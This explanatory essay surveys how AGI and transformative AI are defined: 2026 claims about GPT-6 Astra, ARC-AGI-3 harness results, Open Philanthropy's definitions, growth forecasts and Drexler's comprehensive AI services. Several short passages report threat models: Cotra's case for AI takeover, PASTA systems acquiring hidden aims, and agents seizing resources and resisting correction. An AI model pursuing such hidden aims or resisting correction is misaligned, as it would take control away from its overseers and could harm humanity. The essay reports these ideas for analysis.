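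ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs, as a measure of how much experience it took to learn the game. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve all of the games, but when the test appeared in March 2026, the best models could solve almost none. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a post by the blogger ddxgz, reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

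### The claims

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing that day, Brockman said that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His most direct statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, citing The Verge).

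Brockman was speaking for himself. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, and Brockman told reporters that readers could decide whether the model qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", in remarks that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes from The New Stack.

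Without a stated definition, journalists supplied different ones. Business Standard used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model that was generally smarter than humans but needed constant supervision would meet the second definition but not the first.

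Brockman made a more careful claim in the Stratechery interview, before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This prediction is as much about people's opinions as about machines, so a survey would test it better than a benchmark.

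Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Nvidia's hardware in the same post. Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang's interest in selling processors is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it does not make his claim false.

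### Astra's results

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

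Astra had never taken many of these tests. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The results that did exist were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow, the figure was 41.4 per cent. It would be unusual for a person to excel at research mathematics but fail at most routine office procedures, though these percentages are shares of tasks chosen for their difficulty and do not show how a person would do on the same ones.

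One proposal on the list does have a pass mark. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to them in replying to Huang. Morris and colleagues had objected to an earlier list of five tasks by Marcus because passing them all may not show that a system is AGI, even if failing some may show that it is not. The same objection could apply to the ten tasks, but two people who disagree about AI can at least use them to settle a bet.

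The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Astra gets credit only for its own part if AGI has to be one system, but if a group of systems can count, as in Drexler's model, what matters is what OpenAI's models can do together.

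ARC-AGI-3 produced the most widely quoted and most misunderstood figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games).

| Setup | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company | Only the notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,098 |
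| Provider adapter, fitted to OpenAI's models | Its hidden reasoning as well, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the older model's score came from the standard setup, and admits that the site's own launch coverage got this wrong. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

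With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points above its best result on the standard setup at maximum effort. Apparently, Astra could work out the games but lost most of its marks on the standard setup because it lost track of its own reasoning. A person playing the games would not have that problem. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, although they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Here the adapter supplied no knowledge of the games, so the 99.9 per cent score is a reasonable measure of OpenAI's system. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test under it.

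By Chollet's definition, Astra's efficiency matters more than its score. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and calls the result a material milestone. But Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332. There are 135 games, according to ddxgz, and Astra played only some of them in the scored runs, but even if it had played them all, that run would have cost about $128 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 a game, bonus included. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at much greater expense, and a definition that requires only learning "as efficiently as a human" does not specify which kind of efficiency counts.

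ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals. But it sees Astra as a marked jump in what the best systems can do, and is now considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

Tests of office work are more relevant to the charter's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. Astra was also faster than its predecessor at operating a computer. A task on OSWorld 2.0 took it about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 per cent.

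Morris and colleagues wanted benchmarks of this kind, built from tasks that people value outside the test. Astra's scores of 59.3 per cent here and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench suggest that it still could not finish much of this work on its own. Neither score measures whether it outperforms people, as the charter requires. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark, but it could fall short of him and still match most people.

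On the Levels of AGI scale, Astra is clearly past the Emerging level on many tasks and far above the human median on some. Whether it is Competent on *most* cognitive tasks is undecided, because nobody has agreed on the list of tasks or the share it must pass. Legg, who helped to write both DeepMind frameworks, still treated even "Minimal AGI" as a future event in November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, whether a model counts as AGI could depend solely on how memory is scored. If notes in a scratchpad do not count, a model with no other long-term storage cannot score above 90 per cent.

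### Why the disputes grew

ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reported that AI experts questioned Brockman's claim, and some of them would blame the word itself. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has offered another explanation, which is that disputes over a definition grow as the target gets nearer, even if the concept is sound.

Some invented dates show how this could happen. Suppose AI meets five reasonable definitions of AGI in 2023, 2026, 2027, 2029 and 2033. In 1993, all five dates are 30 to 40 years away, so people who hold different definitions can agree that AGI is several decades off and hardly notice that they mean different things. By the end of 2026, one of them thinks AGI arrived three years ago and another thinks it is seven years away. The earliest and latest dates are still ten years apart, but in 1993 that gap was small compared with the wait for any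 of them.

The same thing happens with concepts that nobody calls incoherent. Two drivers 500 kilometres from Paris can agree on how far they have to go without settling whether Paris begins at the ring road or the outer suburbs. Once they reach the suburbs, they may well argue about whether they have arrived.

The opposing view is that AGI never named one thing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects widely varying definitions. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's. Another requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. These two differ mainly in strictness, so they fit easily into Irving's argument as two places on one road. But the paper also includes an account in which intelligence depends on values and on who measures it and where, and on that account there may be no single road.

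We can tell the two views apart by checking whether the definitions agree on which of two systems is closer to AGI. If they differ only in strictness, they should nearly always agree, and for the most part they do. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Astra did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI-3, which is based on quite a different idea of intelligence. Morris and colleagues also fitted several rival definitions onto a single scale, which would have been impossible if the definitions had nothing in common.

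Irving's argument explains why the disputes became loud in 2026 and why so many of them concern where to draw a line, but it does not explain the substantial disagreements over what the line should measure, which existed from the start. A model that improves by reading ten times as much is closer to AGI for Agüera y Arcas but not for Bach. A system that never acts without instructions could reach the top performance level in Levels of AGI and still fail the charter's test of autonomy. Gubrud's 1997 definition and Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition already differed over whether to compare machines with people at all, and AGI was not near enough then to explain the difference.

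Ambiguous definitions account for some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but not all of it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. Even when people share a definition, work in the same organisation, and have similar training and the same data, they often reach very different conclusions.

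## How Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. It had to choose its grants while experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive. That May, its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the organisation preferred the term "transformative AI".

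### A yardstick for comparing causes

Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply. It also practised "hits-based giving", which means backing long shots that would matter enormously if they worked. Karnofsky therefore asked of any cause what its largest imaginable effect would be, even if that effect was unlikely. For US policy, the answer had been changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI he used a higher standard, which most causes fail, and asked whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he thought both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

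A funder who ranks causes this way can set aside many of the usual arguments about machine minds. Karnofsky gave the example of whether and when an AI system might have humanlike consciousness and emotions; a system without either could still transform the economy.

The yardstick also let him compare AI with other kinds of development that might change the world as much, including very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and biology advanced enough to modify the human brain. He doubted that most of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, though he made an exception for pandemics, and he thought strong progress in AI could make almost any of them happen sooner. The term "AGI" would not have helped with this comparison, because nobody can say whether a machine that matches people at cognitive tasks matters more than a pandemic without first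 working out what the machine would do to the world.

### Two definitions

Most people quote only the rough definition, which requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this left much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the AI can do | What must also happen |
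|---|---|---|
| Science | Everything human scientists would have to do to develop some other technology, without their help | People come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale |
| Work | Tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, unaided and for roughly what people would cost | Nothing |
| AI-centred technology | Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar, at a very advanced level | The technology is itself the main driver of the transition |

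The work condition is the easiest to test, because an evaluator could in principle check it in a laboratory before any employer had used the system. It is also more precise than the definition in OpenAI's charter, because Karnofsky allowed work to be counted by either jobs or wages and fixed the year to use. In the imaginary town from the discussion of the charter, the AI did better than people at work that earned 55 per cent of all wages, but it could take over only a fifth of the jobs. A system that could do the same across the whole world would qualify on wages alone if it charged about as much as the workers did. Later cuts in lawyers' pay would not change that, because the year is fixed.

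Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI that could do most jobs cheaply would meet the work condition even if its makers kept it switched off and it transformed nothing. AI that never learned to do research alone but made human scientists twenty times as productive would meet the rough definition if their inventions transformed the world. It might still meet none of the three conditions, because the science condition requires AI that could manage without people. He added this requirement to exclude the research tools of 2016, though he acknowledged that people and AI together might make faster progress than AI alone. He thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite probably meet the rough one, and he used the detailed one for his forecast.

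### From AGI to transformative AI, and back

An AGI would probably be transformative. Karnofsky took his definition of AGI from Wikipedia, which at the time described a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a machine would probably meet the work condition, and a technology that met that condition would probably change the world enough to satisfy the rough definition. Neither step is certain. For example, a machine that could do any desk job but cost $10,000 an hour to run would still be an AGI by Wikipedia's wording, which does not mention cost, but almost no employer would want it.

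The inference does not work in reverse, because an AI system could have enormous effects through a few abilities. Karnofsky gave three illustrations:

- AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up science or technology in general.
- AI that accelerates progress in a few very important sciences and is of limited use elsewhere.
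- AI that interprets huge amounts of surveillance data, a job that would otherwise need huge numbers of people. He thought that whether this counted would depend on how it played out.

He gave two reasons for including cases like these. First, they might deserve a funder's attention even if their benefits and risks differed from those of a superintelligence. Second, they affected his estimate of how soon transformative AI might arrive, because an outcome that can happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them. Suppose someone sees a 6 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years, and a further 5 per cent chance that narrower AI transforms the world in that time without AGI. If any AGI would be transformative, this person's estimate for transformative AI within 20 years is 11 per cent.

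Small differences of this sort mattered because Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He wrote that without this estimate AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. He had argued against "Pascal's Mugging", reasoning in which a huge potential benefit justifies acting on a minuscule probability that nobody can estimate, and he thought that 10 per cent was high enough and well enough supported to escape the objection. Readers had to take much of the support on trust, because it came largely from undocumented conversations, above all with three friends who were AI researchers. One of them was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were not a representative sample.

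A term this inclusive is a problem for safety strategy because an argument about one kind of transformative AI may not hold for the others. Open Philanthropy's annotated reading list on AI includes a 2022 essay in which Ajeya Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead and train the most powerful systems they can in the most straightforward way. Her argument covers one path to transformative AI. A government that used obedient surveillance software to make itself impossible to remove would also have transformed its society, without an AI takeover. Research on making AI follow its operators' intentions might prevent a takeover, but it would do little to stop such a government, whose AI would already be doing what its operators want.

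### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people misunderstood the definition when they first met it. He partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale Open Philanthropy had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

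Muehlhauser's chart is slightly at odds with Karnofsky's first illustration, which included a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution. The Scientific Revolution made little immediate difference on the charted measures. Such a speed-up might count as transformative because of the technology it eventually leads to, but that technology might take a long time to arrive.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, wrote that his colleague Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, to between 20 and 30 per cent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, so the upper figure is a tenfold acceleration. The definition is modelled on the industrial revolution, during which annual growth also rose roughly tenfold, from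 about 0.1 to about 1 per cent.

An economy that grows at a rate of g per year doubles in ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 3 per cent growth, this is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30 per cent, it is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years, if the economy starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (the average since 1900) | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 10% (Satya Nadella's benchmark for AGI) | 7.3 | 2.6 |
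| 20% (the lower end of Cotra's range) | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 89 years to expand as much as one growing at 30 per cent does in ten. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. Even Nadella's benchmark, which is considered demanding, would fall well short of transformative AI by this standard.

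Davidson argues that AI could cause such growth by removing a bottleneck, the limited number of human workers. A billion good laptops would make many workers more productive, but the tenth billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be left to use them. If AI could do any work that a person does with a laptop, every new laptop could come with an AI worker to use it. Standard growth models often predict explosive growth when economists add the assumption that AI can replace human workers.

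A second argument comes from long-run history. For thousands of years, new ideas such as better farming methods fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. This feedback broke down around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth settled at a fairly steady rate. AI that could have ideas might restore the feedback, since its ideas could lead to better chips and software, which would run more AI. But AI would have to be able to replace people in a very wide range of tasks, including advanced research, founding companies and upgrading factories. If one essential task still needed people, their pace of work would limit growth. Davidson gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to explosive growth this century, and at least 25 per cent to growth slowing so much by 2100 that the economy takes about 50 years to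 double.

The historical analogy has a weakness. A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent and a rise from 3 to 30 per cent are both tenfold, but the first adds less than one percentage point to annual growth and the second adds 27. It is hard to see why growth should rise by the same ratio again rather than by the same number of percentage points. Economists still disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of world growth above 30 per cent a year with Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2 per cent over a decade.

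The growth version is also narrower than Karnofsky's definition. AI-run surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent could qualify under his third condition while growth stayed at 3 per cent or fell. A paper that forecasts "transformative AI" as a growth rate therefore leaves out some outcomes, mostly bad ones, that Open Philanthropy wanted the term to include.

### Levels of transformation

Other researchers adopted the term but changed the threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This is close to Karnofsky's work condition, except that his requires only that the AI be capable of replacing people. The survey's definition is deliberately neutral about design, so it covers AGI and superintelligence and is consistent with Drexler's comprehensive AI services.

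In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought that one threshold was not enough, because authors were using "transformative" for changes as different as a new tool in banking and the end of the industrial age. They proposed that a change is transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. An attempt to abolish electricity today, for example, would very probably cost a catastrophic number of lives, since health care and trade depend on it. They then separated transformative changes by how much of life they affect and how extreme they are.

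| Level | What the AI has the potential to change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, often with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As above, and so extreme that measures of human progress change radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

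The scheme is useful because it lets people describe AI that matters as much as electricity but no more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hoped the middle level would appeal to researchers who thought anything on the scale of the industrial revolution was centuries away or impossible. They also thought existing AI could be narrowly transformative if it were more widely used, and gave surveillance and swarms of armed drones as examples.

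But the scheme also made the vocabulary harder to follow. It used *radically* transformative AI for what Karnofsky had called transformative AI, and the unmodified term for a much smaller change. Someone who writes that transformative AI is likely within ten years may be predicting a change on the scale of electricity or one on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a reader has to find out which definition the author uses before disagreeing.

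### AI that automates science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described one route to transformation, through AI that could do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

PASTA builds on the science condition in the 2016 definition, and Karnofsky proposed it partly to get rid of what he called "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. It could be a single system or a collection of systems, none of which would have to be an AGI. He imagined some AIs writing papers, others checking the papers for originality and errors, and "manager" AIs dividing up the work. Companies might build these systems for separate commercial reasons, without anyone planning the whole, until together the systems could do all the research jobs that had once required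 a person.

The description doesn't specify how much faster science would go. A collection of AI systems that replaced every scientist but worked at the same pace and cost would count as PASTA, but might not transform much. Karnofsky expects a larger effect because AI systems can copy themselves, while the number of human researchers grows slowly. If the systems were as good as people at building more such systems, each improvement would add to the workforce that made the next one, which is Davidson's feedback loop applied to research.

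The change of focus also matters for safety. PASTA systems might acquire aims that their designers did not intend and could not see, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes and many came to care more about status or pleasure. Karnofsky thought that this could end in human extinction, with or without AGI. A laboratory whose systems could do all of its research therefore could not assume it was safe just because those systems fell short of AGI, for example by being unable to do a plumber's job or understand a joke.

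### A new name for the programme

On 15 October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) gives two main reasons. Some people had concluded from the grants that Open Philanthropy opposed AI, or even technological progress in general, and it wanted to correct them. It also thought that some of the best opportunities might lie in securing AI's largest benefits, and the old name covered only risks. A footnote adds that it is better to say what you are for than what you are against, and that the new name is shorter.

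Open Philanthropy kept the same priorities and standards for choosing grants after the renaming, and the vast majority of the money still went to work on preventing catastrophes. It defended this emphasis by arguing that markets neglect such work, competition tempts companies to spend too little on safety, and governments had responded slowly. So the renaming was mostly about how the programme looked to outsiders. "Transformative" suited that purpose because it doesn't imply that the transformation will be good or bad, so people who hope for cures can use it, as can people who fear extinction.

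Open Philanthropy has not always kept to Karnofsky's meaning. The introduction to its reading list describes transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. An AI that excelled only at chemistry would not fit that description, though Karnofsky wanted the term to include such systems. It is understandable that others treat the term as a synonym for AGI when the people who popularised it explain it this way.

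### The problem of hindsight

The rough definition classifies a system by its effects, so the label may come too late to be useful. Someone watching a steam engine pump water out of a mine in the 1780s might have had no idea that historians would later place the machine near the start of a new age. Under this definition, people in the AI industry will likewise know that a system was transformative only once the transformation is under way.

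Even in hindsight, it may be hard to tell whether AI has met Karnofsky's science condition, because the condition depends on which technology people eventually credit. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians still disagree, after two centuries, about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution, and that no single technology clearly caused change on that scale.

The usual reply is to define transformative AI by what it *could* do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included the word "potential" in all three of their levels for this reason, and Karnofsky meant his detailed definition to help a person judge whether transformative AI had arrived. Cotra's growth definition is similar, because it depends on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable. Muehlhauser suggested a middle position, in which AI might make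 a transformation more or less inevitable by a certain date, though its effects would appear only later.

This answers the objection for the work condition, which evaluators could test with tasks and prices. For the other conditions, it replaces a judgement about the past with an uncertain forecast about potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named two technologies that might bring about their middle level, language models and offline reinforcement learning (which trains a system to make decisions from records of past ones), but as examples, not predictions. They thought AI researchers would probably find language models the more plausible of the two.

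How much this matters depends on how the label is used. A funder makes grants before AI becomes transformative and needs only a rough probability that it will, so it can use a definition that nobody can apply with certainty until later. Two companies that wanted a contract to end on the day AI became transformative would have far more trouble than OpenAI and Microsoft had with AGI.

### The conditions in 2026

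AI has come closest to meeting the science condition. OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly nine decades, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. OpenAI has also announced new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including geometry, cryptography and complexity. Karnofsky's condition is broader. It covers everything it takes to develop a technology, which usually includes building prototypes and running experiments, some of which fail for mundane reasons. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so AI that can solve these problems is further from being an automated scientist than it might have seemed in 2016.

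The evidence on day-to-day research is better, at least within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that required code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. If people learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate rises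 even when the model stays the same.

A success rate of 46 per cent is useful to a researcher who checks the results, but it falls far short of "unaided" work. Suppose a project has ten such tasks in a row, each must succeed at the first attempt, and success at one does not affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of finishing without help is 0.46 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 2,400. At 79 per cent it would be about 1 in 11. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can notice mistakes and try again, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work could contain errors that took people substantial effort to correct.

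The ideas still came mostly from people. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited a person with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they worked ideas out in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said that their own idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all their central ideas. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last much longer. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. If that system arrives and works on more than AI, it may well meet the science condition.

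The work condition is further off, because it covers the whole world's jobs or wages. GPT-6 Astra had failed more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench, and the condition also takes cost into account. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day. If both figures describe the same typical person, an agent's workday cost about $420. That is cheap compared with an AI researcher in San Francisco, but far more than most of the world's workers earn in a day. The comparison is rough, since an agent may do more or less in a workday than a person.

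So far the economy shows little sign of a transition. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how building data centres had affected GDP. He found that by the third quarter of 2026 it had raised GDP by a total of about 0.3 per cent since the boom began, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on data centres had risen to 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

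The 0.3 per cent is weaker evidence about transformative AI than it may seem, because it measures the effect of buying and building the machines and excludes what people achieve with them. The evidence on use is more relevant, and it also points to small effects. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effects on productivity growth and the labour market appear small so far, and attribute the recent rise in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June, before the autumn's models were released.

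The AI of 2026 may still have transformative *potential*. Carollo and colleagues also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and past technologies of this kind raised productivity only after businesses had reorganised around them. The small effects could be due to slow adoption or to AI being less useful than its test scores suggest, and the national statistics are not yet enough to tell which. They do show that growth on Davidson's scale has not begun.

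In July, Furman told a Chinese business journalist, Feng Difan (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that he expected annual growth in US labour productivity to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 per cent growth and in about 28 years at 2.5 per cent. If that increase lasted and extended across the economy, it would probably make AI transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle sense, as electricity was, but it would fall far short of Cotra's threshold for transformative AI.

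## Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that many AI systems, none of them an AGI, could together provide general capability of every kind. He called such a collection comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Karnofsky's PASTA, described two years later, could also take this form. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the report, which began as a series of documents that Drexler shared with AI safety researchers from December 2016. Its 40 sections overlap, so readers have to assemble the argument from several places.

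### The picture Drexler opposed

Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, could happen in many ways, but safety researchers usually imagined it inside a single agent. The agent improves its own software, the improved version is better at making improvements, and after enough rounds it is far more capable than humanity. In the usual model, the agent also has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it always takes the action with the highest expected value. For example, it would prefer a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, with a 50% chance of one worth 0, to a certain outcome worth 4, because half of 10 is 5.

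Such an agent could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a machine built to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later argued more generally that agents with very different goals might all try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because doing so would help with a very wide range of goals. If so, people would have to give the agent the right values before it became too powerful to correct.

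Drexler agrees that an intelligence explosion could happen and that an agent like this might be catastrophic, but he denies that the explosion requires such an agent. In his view, people connect the two because human intelligence is the only high intelligence they know. Human minds evolved to keep a body alive, and each learns from its own experience, whereas software does not have to survive from one job to the next and can learn from data gathered by thousands of other copies. Even the abstract rational agent began as an idealised human decision maker, so researchers who use it are fitting AI into what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot".

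### From automated research to general capability

Drexler starts from the way engineers already make AI systems. His argument has five steps.

1. AI research and development consists of many tasks, such as writing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and testing products. None of them requires competence at everything.
2. Advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks. These are human tasks, so AI will gradually automate them too.
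3. Each newly automated task speeds up research, including research on how to automate the remaining tasks.
4. Faster research produces more AI services, some of which develop new services on request.
5. The set of services approaches full coverage. If a client wants something that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can.

The set of services as a whole then has general capability, though no single service does. Anyone who rejects the second step because they think AI will never automate some human tasks must also reject AGI in the usual sense, so the step is no reason to prefer Drexler's model to its rival.

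Drexler had some evidence that the process was under way. By 2017, researchers were using machine learning to find better neural network designs and training rules. People still had to define the range of designs a program searched, and he expected fundamental new ideas to depend on people for some time.

Partial automation can still make a large difference. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days of that work ten times as fast. The project now takes 19 days, so research is about five times as fast. But as long as people do the other ten days' work at their old pace, no improvement in AI can bring the total below ten days. Davidson later described this bottleneck for the whole economy, and it explains why Drexler says that automation approaches completeness "asymptotically".

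In this process, one service finds a better training method, other services use it to build better tools, and those tools help with the next round of research. No system has to rewrite itself. Drexler compares this to how human researchers already improve AI, through loosely connected projects. He thinks giving all the work to one self-improving agent would make it harder, because the agent would need all the same abilities and a way to integrate them.

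Drexler also thinks that people could supervise automated AI research without slowing it down much. In his view, people limit the speed of research when they take part in it, but they need not when they set its objectives or monitor its results from outside. Basic research on algorithms could run very fast under outside supervision because its products do not act on the world directly. Applications do, but their developers need to consult people anyway to find out what those people want. This is reassuring only if the research systems really are cut off from the world and the people monitoring them can understand the results quickly enough to intervene.

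### A bounded job with broad knowledge

A service does a bounded job for a client, which may be a person or another program, so services can use each other. A service that designs aircraft might use separate services for aerodynamics, materials and cost estimates, and a conversational service might find out what the customer wants.

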